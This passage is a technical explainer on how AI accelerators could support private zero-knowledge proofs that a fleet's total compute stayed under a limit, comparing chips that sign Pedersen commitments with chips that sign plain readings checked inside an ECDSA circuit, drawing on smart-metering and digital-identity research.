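# Signed commitments or signed readings: two ways for AI chips to support private proofs of total compute

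## The claim to be proved and the parts of a proof

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks need, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Regulators use the amount of that arithmetic as a rough stand-in for what a model can do. The EU AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs, single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication). Developers report their own totals, and no regulator has an independent technical way to check them, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

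Proposals for international agreements on AI call for such a check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the term "compute accounting" for a procedure in which an outside party verifies how much AI compute someone used and confirms that declared uses account for nearly all of it. If they do, too little compute is left on those clusters for a large secret training run.

A company or state, the operator, runs many AI chips, each of which counts its own use. The operator claims that their total use over some period was no more than a limit T. A second party, the verifier, does not believe the operator and wants proof. The operator could hand over every chip's count, but those counts would show when a training run began, how long it lasted and how many chips it used. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025)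 worry that leaks from monitoring hardware, or even the fear of them, could speed up a race between developers.

Write aᵢ for the count of chip i at the start of the period and bᵢ for its count at the end. With n chips, the claim is

(b₁ − a₁) + (b₂ − a₂) + … + (bₙ − aₙ) ≤ T.

The verifier sees T and a list of the chips. The proof should convince it that the inequality holds without revealing any a or b, or even the sum on the left.

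### The parts, on a fleet of three chips

Suppose the operator has three chips, A, B and C, and a limit of 100 units.

A counter is a register that goes up as the chip works. The unit could be FLOPs or hours of active use. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, picks clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. A reading is the counter's value at a stated time, together with the chip's identifier and a sequence number. Suppose chip A's counter is at 1,200 at the start of the period and 1,240 at the end, so chip A used 40 units. If chips B and C used 25 and 30, the total is 95.

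A digital signature shows where a message came from and that nobody has altered it. The chip signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For example, chip A might sign the message "chip A, reading 720, value 1,240". If the operator changes 1,240 to 1,210, the check fails. But ordinary signature checking requires the message itself, so the verifier can't confirm the signature on chip A's reading without seeing the reading, which the operator wants to keep private.

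A commitment hides a number while preventing its maker from later claiming a different one. To commit to 40, the maker attaches a long random value to it and publishes the hash of the two (a fixed-length digest from a function that nobody knows how to run backwards). The number and the random value together are called the opening, and anyone who receives it can check it by recomputing the hash. Without the random value, the verifier could find the number by hashing 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched. The commitment is binding if the maker cannot find a second opening with a different number and the same hash. A Pedersen commitment, C = g^m · h^r, also hides and binds a number m using a random value r, and multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers.

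A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The idea dates from 1985. *ZKProphet* (2025) writes the statement as f(x, w) = y, where everyone can see the function f and the input x, but only the prover has w. In the three-chip case, x contains the limit of 100 and the chips' public keys, w contains the readings, and f returns "yes" when the total is within the limit. The verifier learns that the total is at most 100, but not that it is 95 or that chip A was the busiest.

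The circuit is the statement f written as a list of arithmetic constraints, the form that proof systems accept. Adding and subtracting readings fits this form directly, but "at most 100" does not, because it is an inequality. The operator therefore usually supplies the gap between total and limit, 100 − 95 = 5, as seven secret binary digits, 0000101. One constraint per digit, b · (b − 1) = 0, forces that digit to be 0 or 1, and an eighth constraint makes the binary number they form equal the gap. An operator whose true total was 105 would have to write −5 in seven binary digits, which is impossible. Real systems calculate modulo a huge prime, so −5 becomes a very large positive number, which doesn't fit in seven digits either. More constraints usually mean more work for the prover, and a signature check needs vastly more than eight.

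A SNARK, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, is a proof of this kind in a single short message. In the construction the cryptographer Jens Groth published in 2016, the proof consists of three points on elliptic curves and would be the same size for three chips or ten thousand. The operator, who generates the proof, does most of the computation. According to *ZKProphet*, generating a proof takes several minutes, and longer for more complex computations, while the time to verify one stays constant.

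### Who trusts whom

The chip measures its own use and signs its output. The operator owns the chip, stores that output and makes the proof, so the literature often calls the operator the prover. The verifier checks the proof.

The verifier trusts the chip to count correctly and to keep its private key secret. It does not trust the operator to report honestly. The chip can reach the verifier only through the operator, so the verifier assumes that the operator will alter, withhold or swap anything the chip sends. The operator, in turn, does not trust the verifier with the readings. Because the operator physically holds the one device whose count could incriminate it, trusting the chip means betting that it can withstand tampering by the operator.

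In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya considers an agreement between rival states and assumes that each side distrusts any chip it did not make, even after inspection. Cankaya proposes instead putting taps on the network cables between servers to capture evidence of the work and give the verifier signed hashes of it. Cankaya also argues that a total of training FLOPs is too coarse to enforce rules on, for example, which models may run and for what purposes.

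The argument about coarseness concerns which rules are worth having. If the rule is a cap on total use, someone has to prove a total. The argument about distrust is more fundamental, because a verifier that trusts no chip in the operator's building cannot use either of the designs compared in the following sections, however good the cryptography is.

A verifier could try to measure computation from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores using a probe clamped to a GPU's power supply to check that the GPU runs only the work its operator declared, which is a different task from counting computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with analogue measurements. A meter inside the chip therefore remains attractive to anyone who needs to calculate total compute.

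### The example fleet

Later calculations all use the same fleet of 10,000 accelerators with cumulative counters. Each chip issues one signed reading an hour for 30 days, which makes 720 readings per chip and 7.2 million in total. If every chip ran constantly at 10^15 operations a second, a round figure for a modern accelerator, the fleet would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOPs in the month, which is more than the EU threshold for a single model.

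Most of those readings may be unnecessary. If a counter only ever rises, its hourly increases add up to the last value minus the first, so two readings per chip are enough. That makes 20,000 readings for the fleet, 360 times fewer than with hourly readings.

The cancelling depends on a counter that nobody can reset. Suppose chip A's counter climbs from 1,200 to 1,240, the operator winds it back to 1,200, and the chip does another 15 units of work. The first and last readings differ by 15 units, but the chip has done 55. Hourly readings would catch many resets because the value would fall from one hour to the next, but they would miss a rollback small enough to fit inside an hour. A counter that restarts at zero whenever the chip loses power causes a milder version of the same problem, even without tampering, because the operator then needs at least one more reading for each restart. Whether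 the proof needs 7.2 million readings or 20,000 therefore depends mostly on the hardware.

### What current chips can do

Current hardware does not support even the larger figure. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that commercial GPUs, including NVIDIA's high-end H100 data-centre chip, have no tamper-evident or trustworthy way to monitor use. The H100 has no sealed log. Someone with privileged access to the host computer, in this case the operator, can reset, forge or suppress the counter values.

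NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can already sign statements about themselves, a process known as attestation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything a verifier can learn that way. Version 3.0 has 31 claims for each GPU, none of which measures use. They cover such things as the hardware model, a unique identifier, driver and firmware versions, certificate status, secure boot and debug mode.

Usage figures do exist, but they are reported separately from the signed evidence. Fleet Intelligence, an NVIDIA monitoring service that became generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026), streams telemetry from a software agent on the host machine. NVIDIA describes the signed part of the service as integrity evidence, which confirms that a GPU is authentic and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The service is enough for a customer monitoring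 its own fleet, but a verifier who distrusts the host's owner gets an unsigned usage figure from software that the owner controls.

The chips do expose a running total of the energy they consume. NVIDIA's software call *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption* returns the millijoules a GPU has consumed since the driver was last reloaded. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the GA100, the processor in its A100 accelerators.

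The signing key and the counters sit on the same chip, but no trustworthy link connects them. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues called for that link under the name "secure meters". Their starting point is the performance counters that AI chips already include for debugging, which the user can control and reset. A secure meter would count similar things, such as arithmetic operations and memory transfers, but keep the values out of the user's control. For compute accounting, the chip would generate its own key pair, the verifier would receive the public key in advance, and the chip would sign the measurements with the private key.

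They pair this with monotonic counters, which can only increase and keep their value when power is lost. Such a counter is hard to build for a quantity that changes quickly. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip cannot save every increment. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy to write the final value when the power supply fails.

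Their proposal would allow a secure meter to reset under permitted circumstances, such as the renewal of a licence to use the chip. Such a meter needs a pair of readings for each licence period, so the figure of 20,000 for the example fleet would hold only if no chip renewed its licence during the 30 days, or if a separate lifetime counter kept running through the resets.

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by technical readiness and put on-chip compute metering in the category "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would then take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. Adapting the existing performance counters would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary because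 firmware interfaces give access to the counters.

### What a counter's output would look like

The two designs differ in what the chip puts out, so it would help to know what accelerator proposals specify. They specify very little.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) comes closest to specifying a format. It describes flexHEG, a system that adds a separate, auditable "guarantee processor" to monitor the accelerator from inside a secure enclosure. In the paper's worked example of FLOP counting, the log has one entry per accelerator, containing a 16-byte session identifier and a 12-byte count. Twelve bytes can hold numbers up to about 8 × 10^28, and a log covering a million sources takes roughly 30 megabytes. A signed certificate describing the log can accompany data that leaves the system.

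These are plain values under a signature, so the scheme is closer to signed readings than to signed commitments. As it stands, it would not work for the example fleet, because the counter returns to zero with each new session, and each entry identifies a session, where a reading would identify a chip, and has no timestamp or sequence number. Its purpose is also different, since Petrie and Aarne want to count the FLOPs that could have contributed to a particular output, such as a trained model, rather than all of a fleet's compute in a month. The companion paper *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the same records as "receipts" that someone can trace back and sum, and leaves the implementation to Petrie and Aarne.

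Petrie specified a format for messages travelling the opposite way, from a regulator into the chip. Each message is a licence with a device identifier, an allowance of clock cycles, a licence number and the regulator's signature. The IETF Internet-Draft *AIR v1* (2026) defines a signed receipt down to the encoding, but each receipt covers one request to one model, not cumulative use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) advocates hard FLOP limits in hardware, verified through "secure logging or recording", but doesn't describe what a log entry contains. The forum post *Governing the Hardware Substrate* calls for zero-knowledge proofs of aggregate FLOP consumption in a couple of sentences, but doesn't give a counter format.

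None of these documents defines a signed, cumulative, per-chip reading, and none has the chip commit to its count. Much of the evidence in later sections therefore comes from smart electricity meters, cameras that sign their images, and digital identity documents. Engineers in those fields have had to prove things about signed data without revealing the data, and some of them have built systems that do this and timed them.

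In the signed-commitment design, the chip commits to its reading and signs the commitment, and the verifier checks that signature openly. In the signed-reading design, the chip signs the plain reading, and the operator proves inside the circuit that the signature is valid. The designs differ in what the chip must do, how much computation the proof takes, how strongly the proof ties the total to genuine hardware output, and what the verifier learns.

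## Design one: the chip signs a commitment

The signed-commitment design comes from electricity metering. Around 2010, utilities were installing smart meters that record a household's consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, so that suppliers could charge more at busy times of day. Such frequent readings also reveal when people get up, cook and go on holiday. Cryptographers looked for a way to let the supplier check a household's bill without seeing the readings. In their schemes, the meter corresponds to the AI chip, the household to the operator, and the supplier to the verifier.

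### Why keep the meter simple

*Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) argues against having the meter calculate the bill itself and send only the result. The meter would need the tariff, so a complex tariff change would require a remote update or a visit. The extra software would also make the meter more expensive and harder to certify, and the supplier would have to trust the software's result.

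In their design, the tamper-resistant part of the meter only measures, commits and signs. It runs no downloaded code and needs no updates. The household does the rest of the calculation on any device it likes, such as a phone, or in a web browser, and the supplier can detect wrong answers caused by bugs or fraud. Extracting one meter's signing key does not help a thief attack the others. Danezis (2016) makes the same case for Britain's meters in *Privacy technology options for smart metering*, arguing that the part that needs certifying can be very small and that everything outside it can run on cheap, insecure equipment.

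Rial and Danezis also wanted meters to support calculations that nobody had thought of when the meters were made. This flexibility matters even more for AI chips, which take years to redesign. A treaty might lower the limit, change the accounting period or start counting some chip models more heavily than others, and a chip that only commits and signs could work under all of those rules. Two of the metering architectures that Ansari surveys are less flexible. One gives the chip an allowance that shrinks with each authorised computation, and the other makes the chip halt at a fixed number of FLOPs. Both build the rule into the chip and apply it to each chip separately, whereas an operator under a fleet-wide cap could move work freely between chips.

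### How the commitments add up

A Pedersen commitment works inside a group, here a set of numbers in which multiplying or dividing any two gives another number in the set. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, uses a group whose number of elements, q, is a large prime, and fixes two of the elements, g and h. The maker of the commitment g^m · h^r draws r at random from the numbers 0 to q − 1.

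A small group is enough to show the arithmetic. Multiplying modulo 23 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the product by 23. The powers of 2 cycle through eleven numbers (2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1), and the powers of 3 cycle through the same eleven in a different order. The example can therefore use g = 2, h = 3 and q = 11.

Suppose one chip has a reading of 3 and draws the random value 4, and another has a reading of 5 and draws 2. Their commitments are

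2^3 · 3^4 = 648 ≡ 4 (mod 23)

2^5 · 3^2 = 288 ≡ 12 (mod 23).

The verifier receives the 4 and the 12 and multiplies them: 4 · 12 = 48 ≡ 2. The operator, who knows the readings and the random values, announces a total reading of 3 + 5 = 8 and a total random value of 4 + 2 = 6. The verifier computes 2^8 · 3^6 and also gets 2, so it accepts 8 as the sum. It has not seen the 3 or the 5. The method works because exponents add when powers are multiplied:

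(g^m₁ · h^r₁) · (g^m₂ · h^r₂) = g^(m₁+m₂) · h^(r₁+r₂).

Similarly, dividing one commitment by another subtracts the committed values. If 3 and 5 are instead the first and last readings of a single chip, the verifier divides the last commitment by the first and gets 12 / 4 = 3. The result is a commitment to 5 − 3 = 2, the chip's use over the period, with the random value 2 − 4 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. This checks out, since 2^2 · 3^9 equals 3 modulo 23.

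The commitment 4 reveals nothing about the reading inside it. It also equals 2^5 · 3^1, so the reading could just as well be 5. For each of the other possible readings from 0 to 10, exactly one random value produces 4. Pedersen proves that this holds in a group of any size, so no amount of computing power can recover a reading from its commitment alone.

The same fact makes the toy group useless for binding, because an operator could open a commitment to 4 as a 3 or a 5. Pedersen shows that anyone with openings of one commitment to two different values can calculate which power of g equals h. That power is easy to find here (2^8 ≡ 3), but in a group with around 2^256 elements nobody knows a practical way to find it. A commitment in the larger group therefore binds, provided that nobody knew the power from the start.

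Totals also wrap around at q, so in the toy group, readings of 6 and 7 would add up to 2. This isn't a problem in a real group, where q is larger than the example fleet's total of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is less than 2^85.

### The protocol for a fleet of chips

Nobody has published this protocol for accelerators, but it follows directly from the metering schemes.

1. The chip makers build the same group, g and h into every chip, and the verifier receives a list of the chips' public keys.
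2. At each reading the chip takes its counter value m and draws a fresh random value r, which the verifier must not be able to predict. It computes C = g^m · h^r and signs the message (identifier, sequence number, C). It gives the operator the message, the signature and the opening, m and r.
3. The operator recomputes C from the opening and checks the signature. In Rial and Danezis's protocol the household does this with every reading and reports a faulty meter if the check fails.
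4. At the end of the period the operator sends the verifier the signed messages that hold each chip's first and last commitments. It keeps the openings.
5. The verifier checks the signatures in the ordinary way, since it can see everything that the chips signed. It makes sure that every chip on its list appears, with the right sequence numbers. Then it divides each chip's last commitment by its first and multiplies the results.

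For the example fleet, step 5 combines 20,000 commitments into one, C* = g^U · h^R, where U is the fleet's total use and R is the matching combination of random values. The operator can now reveal U and R, and the verifier checks that they produce C*. This reveals the total but no single chip's use.

An operator that also wants to hide the total has to prove that U is at most T. The verifier computes g^T / C*, which is a commitment to the gap T − U, and the operator uses a range proof to show that the gap is not negative. For the three-chip fleet, the operator commits separately to each of the gap's seven binary digits and gives a short zero-knowledge proof that each digit is 0 or 1. The verifier raises the seven commitments to the powers 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, multiplies the results, and checks that the product equals the commitment to the gap. A fleet of 10,000 chips also needs only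 one range proof, but with a limit near 2.6 × 10^25 the proof covers about 85 binary digits.

The range proof is the only zero-knowledge part of the protocol, and it contains no signatures, so the operator does not need a proof system that accepts arbitrary circuits.

The verifier can also ask for single readings. Rial and Danezis include a step in which the supplier asks the household to open a particular commitment, and the household, if it agrees, reveals the reading inside. The commitment is binding, so the household cannot reveal a different number. On an accelerator, the secure meters that O'Gara and colleagues propose would count several quantities, including traffic between chips and the use of tensor cores (the circuits that do most of a neural network's arithmetic). With a separate commitment for each quantity, an operator could open the one in dispute and keep the rest hidden.

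### Two billing protocols

Rial and Danezis describe a general protocol and a faster one for simple tariffs. In both, the meter numbers its readings with a counter d. For each reading, it makes one commitment to the consumption and another to anything else that affects the price, such as the time. It then signs d and the two commitments together. These commitments have the same form as Pedersen's and add in the same way, but use a different kind of group, based on the large composite numbers of RSA encryption.

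In the general protocol the supplier writes its tariff as a table and signs each line. Suppose a household pays 2 per unit for the first three units, 5 for the next four and 8 for anything beyond that. A reading of 9 units then costs 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 8 = 42. If the supplier knew which line applied, it would know roughly how large the reading was. So the household commits to the price, 42, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it has the supplier's signature on some line of the table, that the hidden reading falls within that line's range, and that the line's formula gives the hidden price. The supplier checks one such proof per reading, multiplies the price commitments and checks that the household's bill opens the product.

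The fast protocol uses no zero-knowledge proofs. It is for cases where the supplier already knows which formula goes with which reading, as with most time-of-day tariffs, because the meter reports on a fixed schedule. If electricity costs a per unit in some half-hour, the supplier raises that half-hour's commitment to the power a. The result, C^a = g^(am) · h^(ar), is a commitment to the price of that half-hour's electricity. The supplier multiplies these commitments across the billing period, the household reveals the bill and the combined random value, and the supplier checks that they match the product.

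Rial and Danezis timed both protocols on one core of an Intel Xeon server processor. With the larger of their two key sizes and a complicated tariff of 100 lines, the general protocol proved about 24 readings a second and verified 11. The fast protocol proved about 243,000 a second and verified 28,000. The proof for 1,000 readings, roughly three weeks of data, took about 10.6 megabytes with the general protocol and 250 kilobytes with the fast one.

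The fast protocol suits a fleet's total because the verifier knows the weights, which are +1 for each chip's last reading and −1 for its first. Other public weights add almost no work. If the counters record clock cycles, as Petrie proposed, and the fleet contains several chip models, the verifier can raise each chip's result to the power of the number of operations its model performs per cycle. Billing doesn't need a comparison at the end, because a supplier has to learn the bill in order to collect it. An operator that doesn't want to reveal its total adds the range proof to make that comparison.

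Cumulative counters also remove a weakness of the billing protocols. An electricity reading covers only its own half-hour, so a household could lower its bill by leaving some out. The counter d exposes gaps, but a household could still drop the last few readings if the supplier did not know how many to expect. Rial and Danezis suggest that the meter sign a count of its readings at the end of the period, and *Privacy-preserving smart metering revisited* (Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss, 2016) made that count part of the protocol. With a cumulative counter, the last reading already includes all the use recorded earlier. The verifier only has to know which reading should be last, which is simple if the chips report every hour and harder if they are sometimes switched off.

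### Adding across many chips

Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss, in *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid*, point out that Rial and Danezis's protocol does not aggregate across meters. The algebra would allow it, but to open a neighbourhood's total, somebody has to add up the random values of all its households, and those households do not want to hand their openings to anyone. Kursawe and colleagues therefore designed protocols in which each home masks its reading and the masks cancel out across the group. An operator with 10,000 chips does not have this problem, because it already holds all 10,000 sets of openings and can do the addition itself.

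Other metering work does multiply commitments from different devices. *A Comprehensive Review on Privacy-Preserving Metering in Smart Grid for Billing* (2018) describes a scheme in which Pedersen commitments travel up a tree of meters and combine into one for the whole tree. The 2016 protocol lets one household use several meters, such as one in its flat and one in a shared laundry room, so that the supplier sees a single price instead of one per meter. By then, however, Rial and colleagues had switched to meters that sign plain readings. *Privacy-Preserving Billing for Local Energy Markets* (2024) still relies on the addition property of commitments.

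### Which device makes the commitments

In *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing*, Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum (2010) put a small box, the privacy component, on the line between the meter and the supplier. They write that the meter's hardware can stay as it is. This doesn't imply that the box makes the commitments, or that a similar box beside an AI chip could upgrade any chip able to sign its readings.

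The meter makes the commitments using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a secure component that holds the signing key and also signs the commitments. In the prototype, the meter takes 96 readings a day. It sends out the readings, their random values, the commitments, and one signature over the commitments and the number of the first interval. The box intercepts all this and removes the readings and the random values. It fetches the tariff and calculates the bill and the sum of the random values weighted by the same prices. Then it forwards these two sums with the commitments and the meter's signature. The supplier checks the signature, raises each commitment to the price for its interval, multiplies the results together, and checks that the two sums open the product.

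The box neither makes the commitments nor signs them, so the supplier does not have to trust it. The proof of soundness by Jawurek and colleagues starts from the fact that the box cannot forge commitments signed by the TPM. If the box made its own commitments, it could commit to any numbers. The supplier would then need a proof that those numbers match the ones the meter signed, as in the signed-reading design.

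The claim of "unchanged hardware" therefore applies only to meters whose TPM can create commitments as well as signatures, since the same part must do both. The signature must also remain valid after the box removes the readings. The Smart Message Language, a format that some meters use for their reports, allows a separate signature on each column of a table, so the box can delete the columns of readings and random values and leave a valid signature on the commitments. If an AI chip signed the plain reading and the commitment together with one ordinary signature, a verifier would need to see the reading to check the signature, so the reading would not stay private.

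### What does not come free

Multiplying commitments and raising them to public powers produces sums with fixed weights. Any other function of the readings, such as a comparison, a maximum, a table look-up or the product of two hidden numbers, needs a further proof. OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014) gives the same limit for tariffs, which generally need full zero-knowledge proofs once the rate changes at a threshold. It puts the speed of hidden look-ups at 10 to 100 a second.

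For the example fleet, the work needed to prove a rule depends on how many comparisons the rule contains. "The total is at most T" contains one. "No hour's total is above some peak" contains 720, one for each hour, and needs all 7.2 million commitments instead of 20,000. "No chip runs for more than 600 hours" contains 10,000.

Checking that no counter has gone backwards is a comparison too. Suppose a chip's first reading is 1,200, the operator manages to reset it, and its last reading is 15. Dividing the last commitment by the first gives a commitment to −1,185, which cancels 1,185 units of use elsewhere in the fleet. The verifier sees only the product across the fleet, so it can't detect the reset. It could demand a range proof for every chip, or the chip could include a count of its resets in the signed message, in plain view beside the sequence number. The count takes far less work, but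 it has to be designed in before the chip goes into production.

The choice of group is just as hard to change later, because the addition works only if every chip uses the same group and the same g and h. Suppose the second chip in the toy example had used h = 4. Its commitment to 5 with the random value 2 would be 2^5 · 4^2 = 512 ≡ 6, and the product with the first chip's commitment would be 4 · 6 = 24 ≡ 1. The operator's honest opening, 8 and 6, still gives 2, so the verifier would reject a true total. In Rial and Danezis's scheme, the supplier generates the parameters and distributes them to its meters, while Jawurek and colleagues leave distribution out of their scope. An AI fleet may mix chips from several makers and generations, and the makers would have to agree on the parameters in advance. If they used two different sets, the verifier would have two subtotals that it could not multiply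 together, and the operator would have to reveal both or supply another proof to link them.

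## Design two: the chip signs a plain reading and the proof checks the signature

A chip that signs its plain reading makes no commitment, so chip makers have no g and h to agree on.

### The case for leaving the chip alone

In this design the chip does only what signing hardware already does. Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, explain why that matters in digital identity. Suppose a state signs a digital driving licence, and the owner, who keeps it on a phone, wants to prove to a website that they are over 18 without showing a name or date of birth. The fastest signature scheme designed for this purpose, BBS+, relies on a special family of elliptic curves, which Frigo and shelat argue has kept it from wide use. Many states sign with hardware modules that support only RSA and ECDSA, two long-standardised signature schemes. Frigo and shelat gathered from informal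 interviews that these states were unwilling or unable to pay for replacements.

Phones have the same limitation. A phone's secure element, a tamper-resistant chip with its own private key, supports only older standards such as RSA and ECDSA and is hard to change once the phone is in use. To stop people from copying credentials, issuers often require this chip to take part whenever the owner shows one. Faz-Hernández (2021) makes a similar case for proofs that work with the keys organisations already keep in hardware.

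The argument is weaker for AI chips, because nobody has built a secure meter yet and designers could still choose another scheme. But it applies fully to a maker that wants to reuse the signing circuitry it already has for attestation, and to any metered chips that ship before the parties to a treaty choose a proof system.

The operator can also use old readings to answer new questions. *ADSNARK*, a 2015 paper by Backes, Barbosa and colleagues, requires this under the name "data independence", which means that a device should be able to sign its data without knowing what anyone will later compute from it. Signed commitments can also be reused, but anything other than a weighted sum takes extra work. With signed readings, the operator can compute a sum, a maximum or a comparison by adding lines to the circuit. If a treaty replaced its monthly cap with an hourly one, the operator could write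 a new circuit and prove compliance for past months from its archived readings.

### The statement to prove

Call the identifier and sequence number in a reading its label, and the count m. The verifier knows the limit T, the approved public keys and the labels it expects. The operator proves that it knows values m₁, …, m_k and signatures σ₁, …, σ_k such that:

1. every σᵢ is a valid signature on labelᵢ and mᵢ under the approved key of the chip that the label names;
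2. no two labels are the same;
3. w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_k m_k ≤ T.

The public weights w are again +1 for a chip's last reading and −1 for its first, so k is 20,000 for the example fleet.

The rule against repeated labels stops an operator from substituting one chip's reading for another's. Suppose chips A, B and C used 60, 25 and 30 units, a total of 115, when the limit is 100. If the operator could count chip B twice and leave out chip A, it could prove a total of 25 + 25 + 30 = 80 using only genuine signatures. If the verifier writes the list of labels itself, enforcing the rule takes no extra work. An operator that also wants to hide the labels could put them in increasing order and prove that each is larger than the one before. Either way, a chip must never sign two different values under one label, or the operator could choose between them.

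### Putting every signature check in the circuit

Backes and colleagues give a general recipe for such proofs, which they call the generic construction. It starts with a circuit that checks the claim about the readings, here the inequality, and adds a copy of the signature-verification algorithm for every reading. The labels and public keys are public inputs, and the readings and signatures are secret ones. The operator can then use any zero-knowledge SNARK to prove that it knows secret inputs that satisfy the combined circuit.

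In their model, an operator could cheat by getting the verifier to accept a proof that uses a label the device never signed, or by using properly signed labels but making a false claim about the values. Their argument against both relies on a SNARK being a proof of knowledge, which means that one could in principle extract the secret inputs, including the signatures, from an operator that produces acceptable proofs. If any of these signatures covers a label and value that the device never signed, the operator has forged it, which a secure signature scheme makes infeasible. Otherwise the readings are genuine, and the circuit has checked the claim about them.

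Their definition of privacy is also strict. The proof must reveal nothing about the readings, even to a verifier that chose the device's signing key. A state that makes its rival's chips could be in that position.

The construction works with any secure signature scheme, but the circuit must include a full signature verification for each reading. Backes and colleagues considered schemes based on hashing, pairings, RSA and lattices, and found none that a circuit could check with little computation. They assumed a very optimistic minimum of 1,000 multiplications per signature. Even on that assumption, a proof about 1,000 signed values took 491 seconds on a machine with 1 GHz processors, compared with about 20 seconds for the same calculation on unsigned values. They therefore designed a faster scheme, in which the device attaches a different kind of tag to its data.

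### ECDSA, line by line

ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, works with points on a curve. A point is a pair of coordinates (x, y) that satisfies the curve's equation modulo a prime p, and there is a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point G to itself gives 2G, adding G again gives 3G, and the sequence repeats after q steps. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG.

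The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo p = 17, with G = (5, 1) and q = 19, is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the chip's private key is d = 3, so that Q = 3G = (10, 6), and the hash of its reading is e = 5. To sign, the chip picks a random number, say 4, and computes R = 4G = (3, 1). The signature is the pair (r, s), where r = 3 is the x-coordinate of R and s = (e + rd)/4 = 14/4, which is 13 modulo 19 because 4 · 13 = 52 ≡ 14.

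Someone who has the reading, the signature and the public key checks them as follows.

1. Hash the reading to get e = 5.
2. Check that r and s both lie between 1 and q − 1.
3. Find the inverse of s modulo q, which is 3 because 13 · 3 = 39 ≡ 1 (mod 19). Use it to compute u₁ = e · 3 = 15 and u₂ = r · 3 = 9.
4. Do two scalar multiplications, 15G = (3, 16) and 9Q = (13, 7), and add the results to get (3, 1).
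5. Compare the x-coordinate of that point, reduced modulo q, with r. Both are 3, so the signature is valid.

The check works because u₁G + u₂Q equals (e + rd)/s times G, and (e + rd)/s is the random number that the chip picked. A different reading would have a different hash, so the sum would almost certainly be a different point.

### Why a circuit makes this expensive

In the example, the coordinates are numbers modulo 17, while r, s, u₁ and u₂ are numbers modulo 19. On P-256, a widely used standard curve, the two moduli, p and q, are different primes close to 2^256. A proof system has its own modulus, which in most systems is neither p nor q.

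Suppose the proof system calculates modulo 23 and the circuit must compute 9 · 12 modulo 17. The right answer is 6, since 108 = 6 · 17 + 6, but the system gets 108 ≡ 16 (mod 23). The operator supplies the quotient 6 and the remainder 6, and the circuit checks that 9 · 12 = 6 · 17 + 6. But it can check this only modulo 23, so a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 16 also pass. To exclude false answers, the circuit has to split the numbers into pieces so small that no product wraps around, multiply the pieces, handle the carries and prove that every piece is within its range. According to Frigo and shelat, emulating P-256 this way takes 40 to 100 times as many arithmetic operations.

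Emulation adds the most work to the two scalar multiplications. The usual method for computing u₁G goes through the binary digits of u₁, doubling a running total at each digit and adding G whenever the digit is 1. For 256-bit numbers, that means about 256 doublings and up to 256 additions, each of which takes several multiplications modulo p that the circuit has to emulate.

The operator can supply the inverse of s, so the circuit only has to check that multiplying it by s gives 1. But this multiplication is modulo q, as are those for u₁ and u₂, so the circuit has to emulate a second modulus. The final comparison converts an x-coordinate from one modulus to the other, which takes another quotient and more range checks. A circuit for a different curve, audited by Electisec, avoids most of this work by calculating in the matching field, which cut the number of constraints from 1.5 million to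 about 5,000.

The hash takes a lot of computation to prove for another reason. SHA-256, the hash function normally used with P-256, scrambles 32-bit words using bitwise operations such as AND and exclusive-or. A processor handles a whole word in one instruction, but a circuit over a large prime has to treat each bit as a separate number. Proof systems that work directly on bits are more efficient. One of them, Flock, proves standard hashes with under 250 times the work of computing them, according to Rothblum.

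The operator can't avoid this work by revealing e and proving only the rest, because the hash contains no random value, so the verifier could find the count by trial and error.

### How Frigo and shelat cut the cost

Frigo and shelat check the signature in P-256's own field, where multiplying two coordinates takes a single multiplication in the circuit. Other designers avoided this field because their proof systems encode data with a fast algorithm, the number-theoretic transform. The transform needs a number whose powers first reach 1 at an exponent that is a large power of two. Such a number exists modulo p only if that exponent divides p − 1, and for P-256, p − 1 has only one factor of 2. But Frigo and shelat (2026) show in *ZK for legacy schemes* that p² − 1 has 97 factors of 2, so they do the transform in a larger field with p² elements. The transform is about four times slower there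 than in a convenient prime field of the same size, though this slowdown is small compared with that of emulation.

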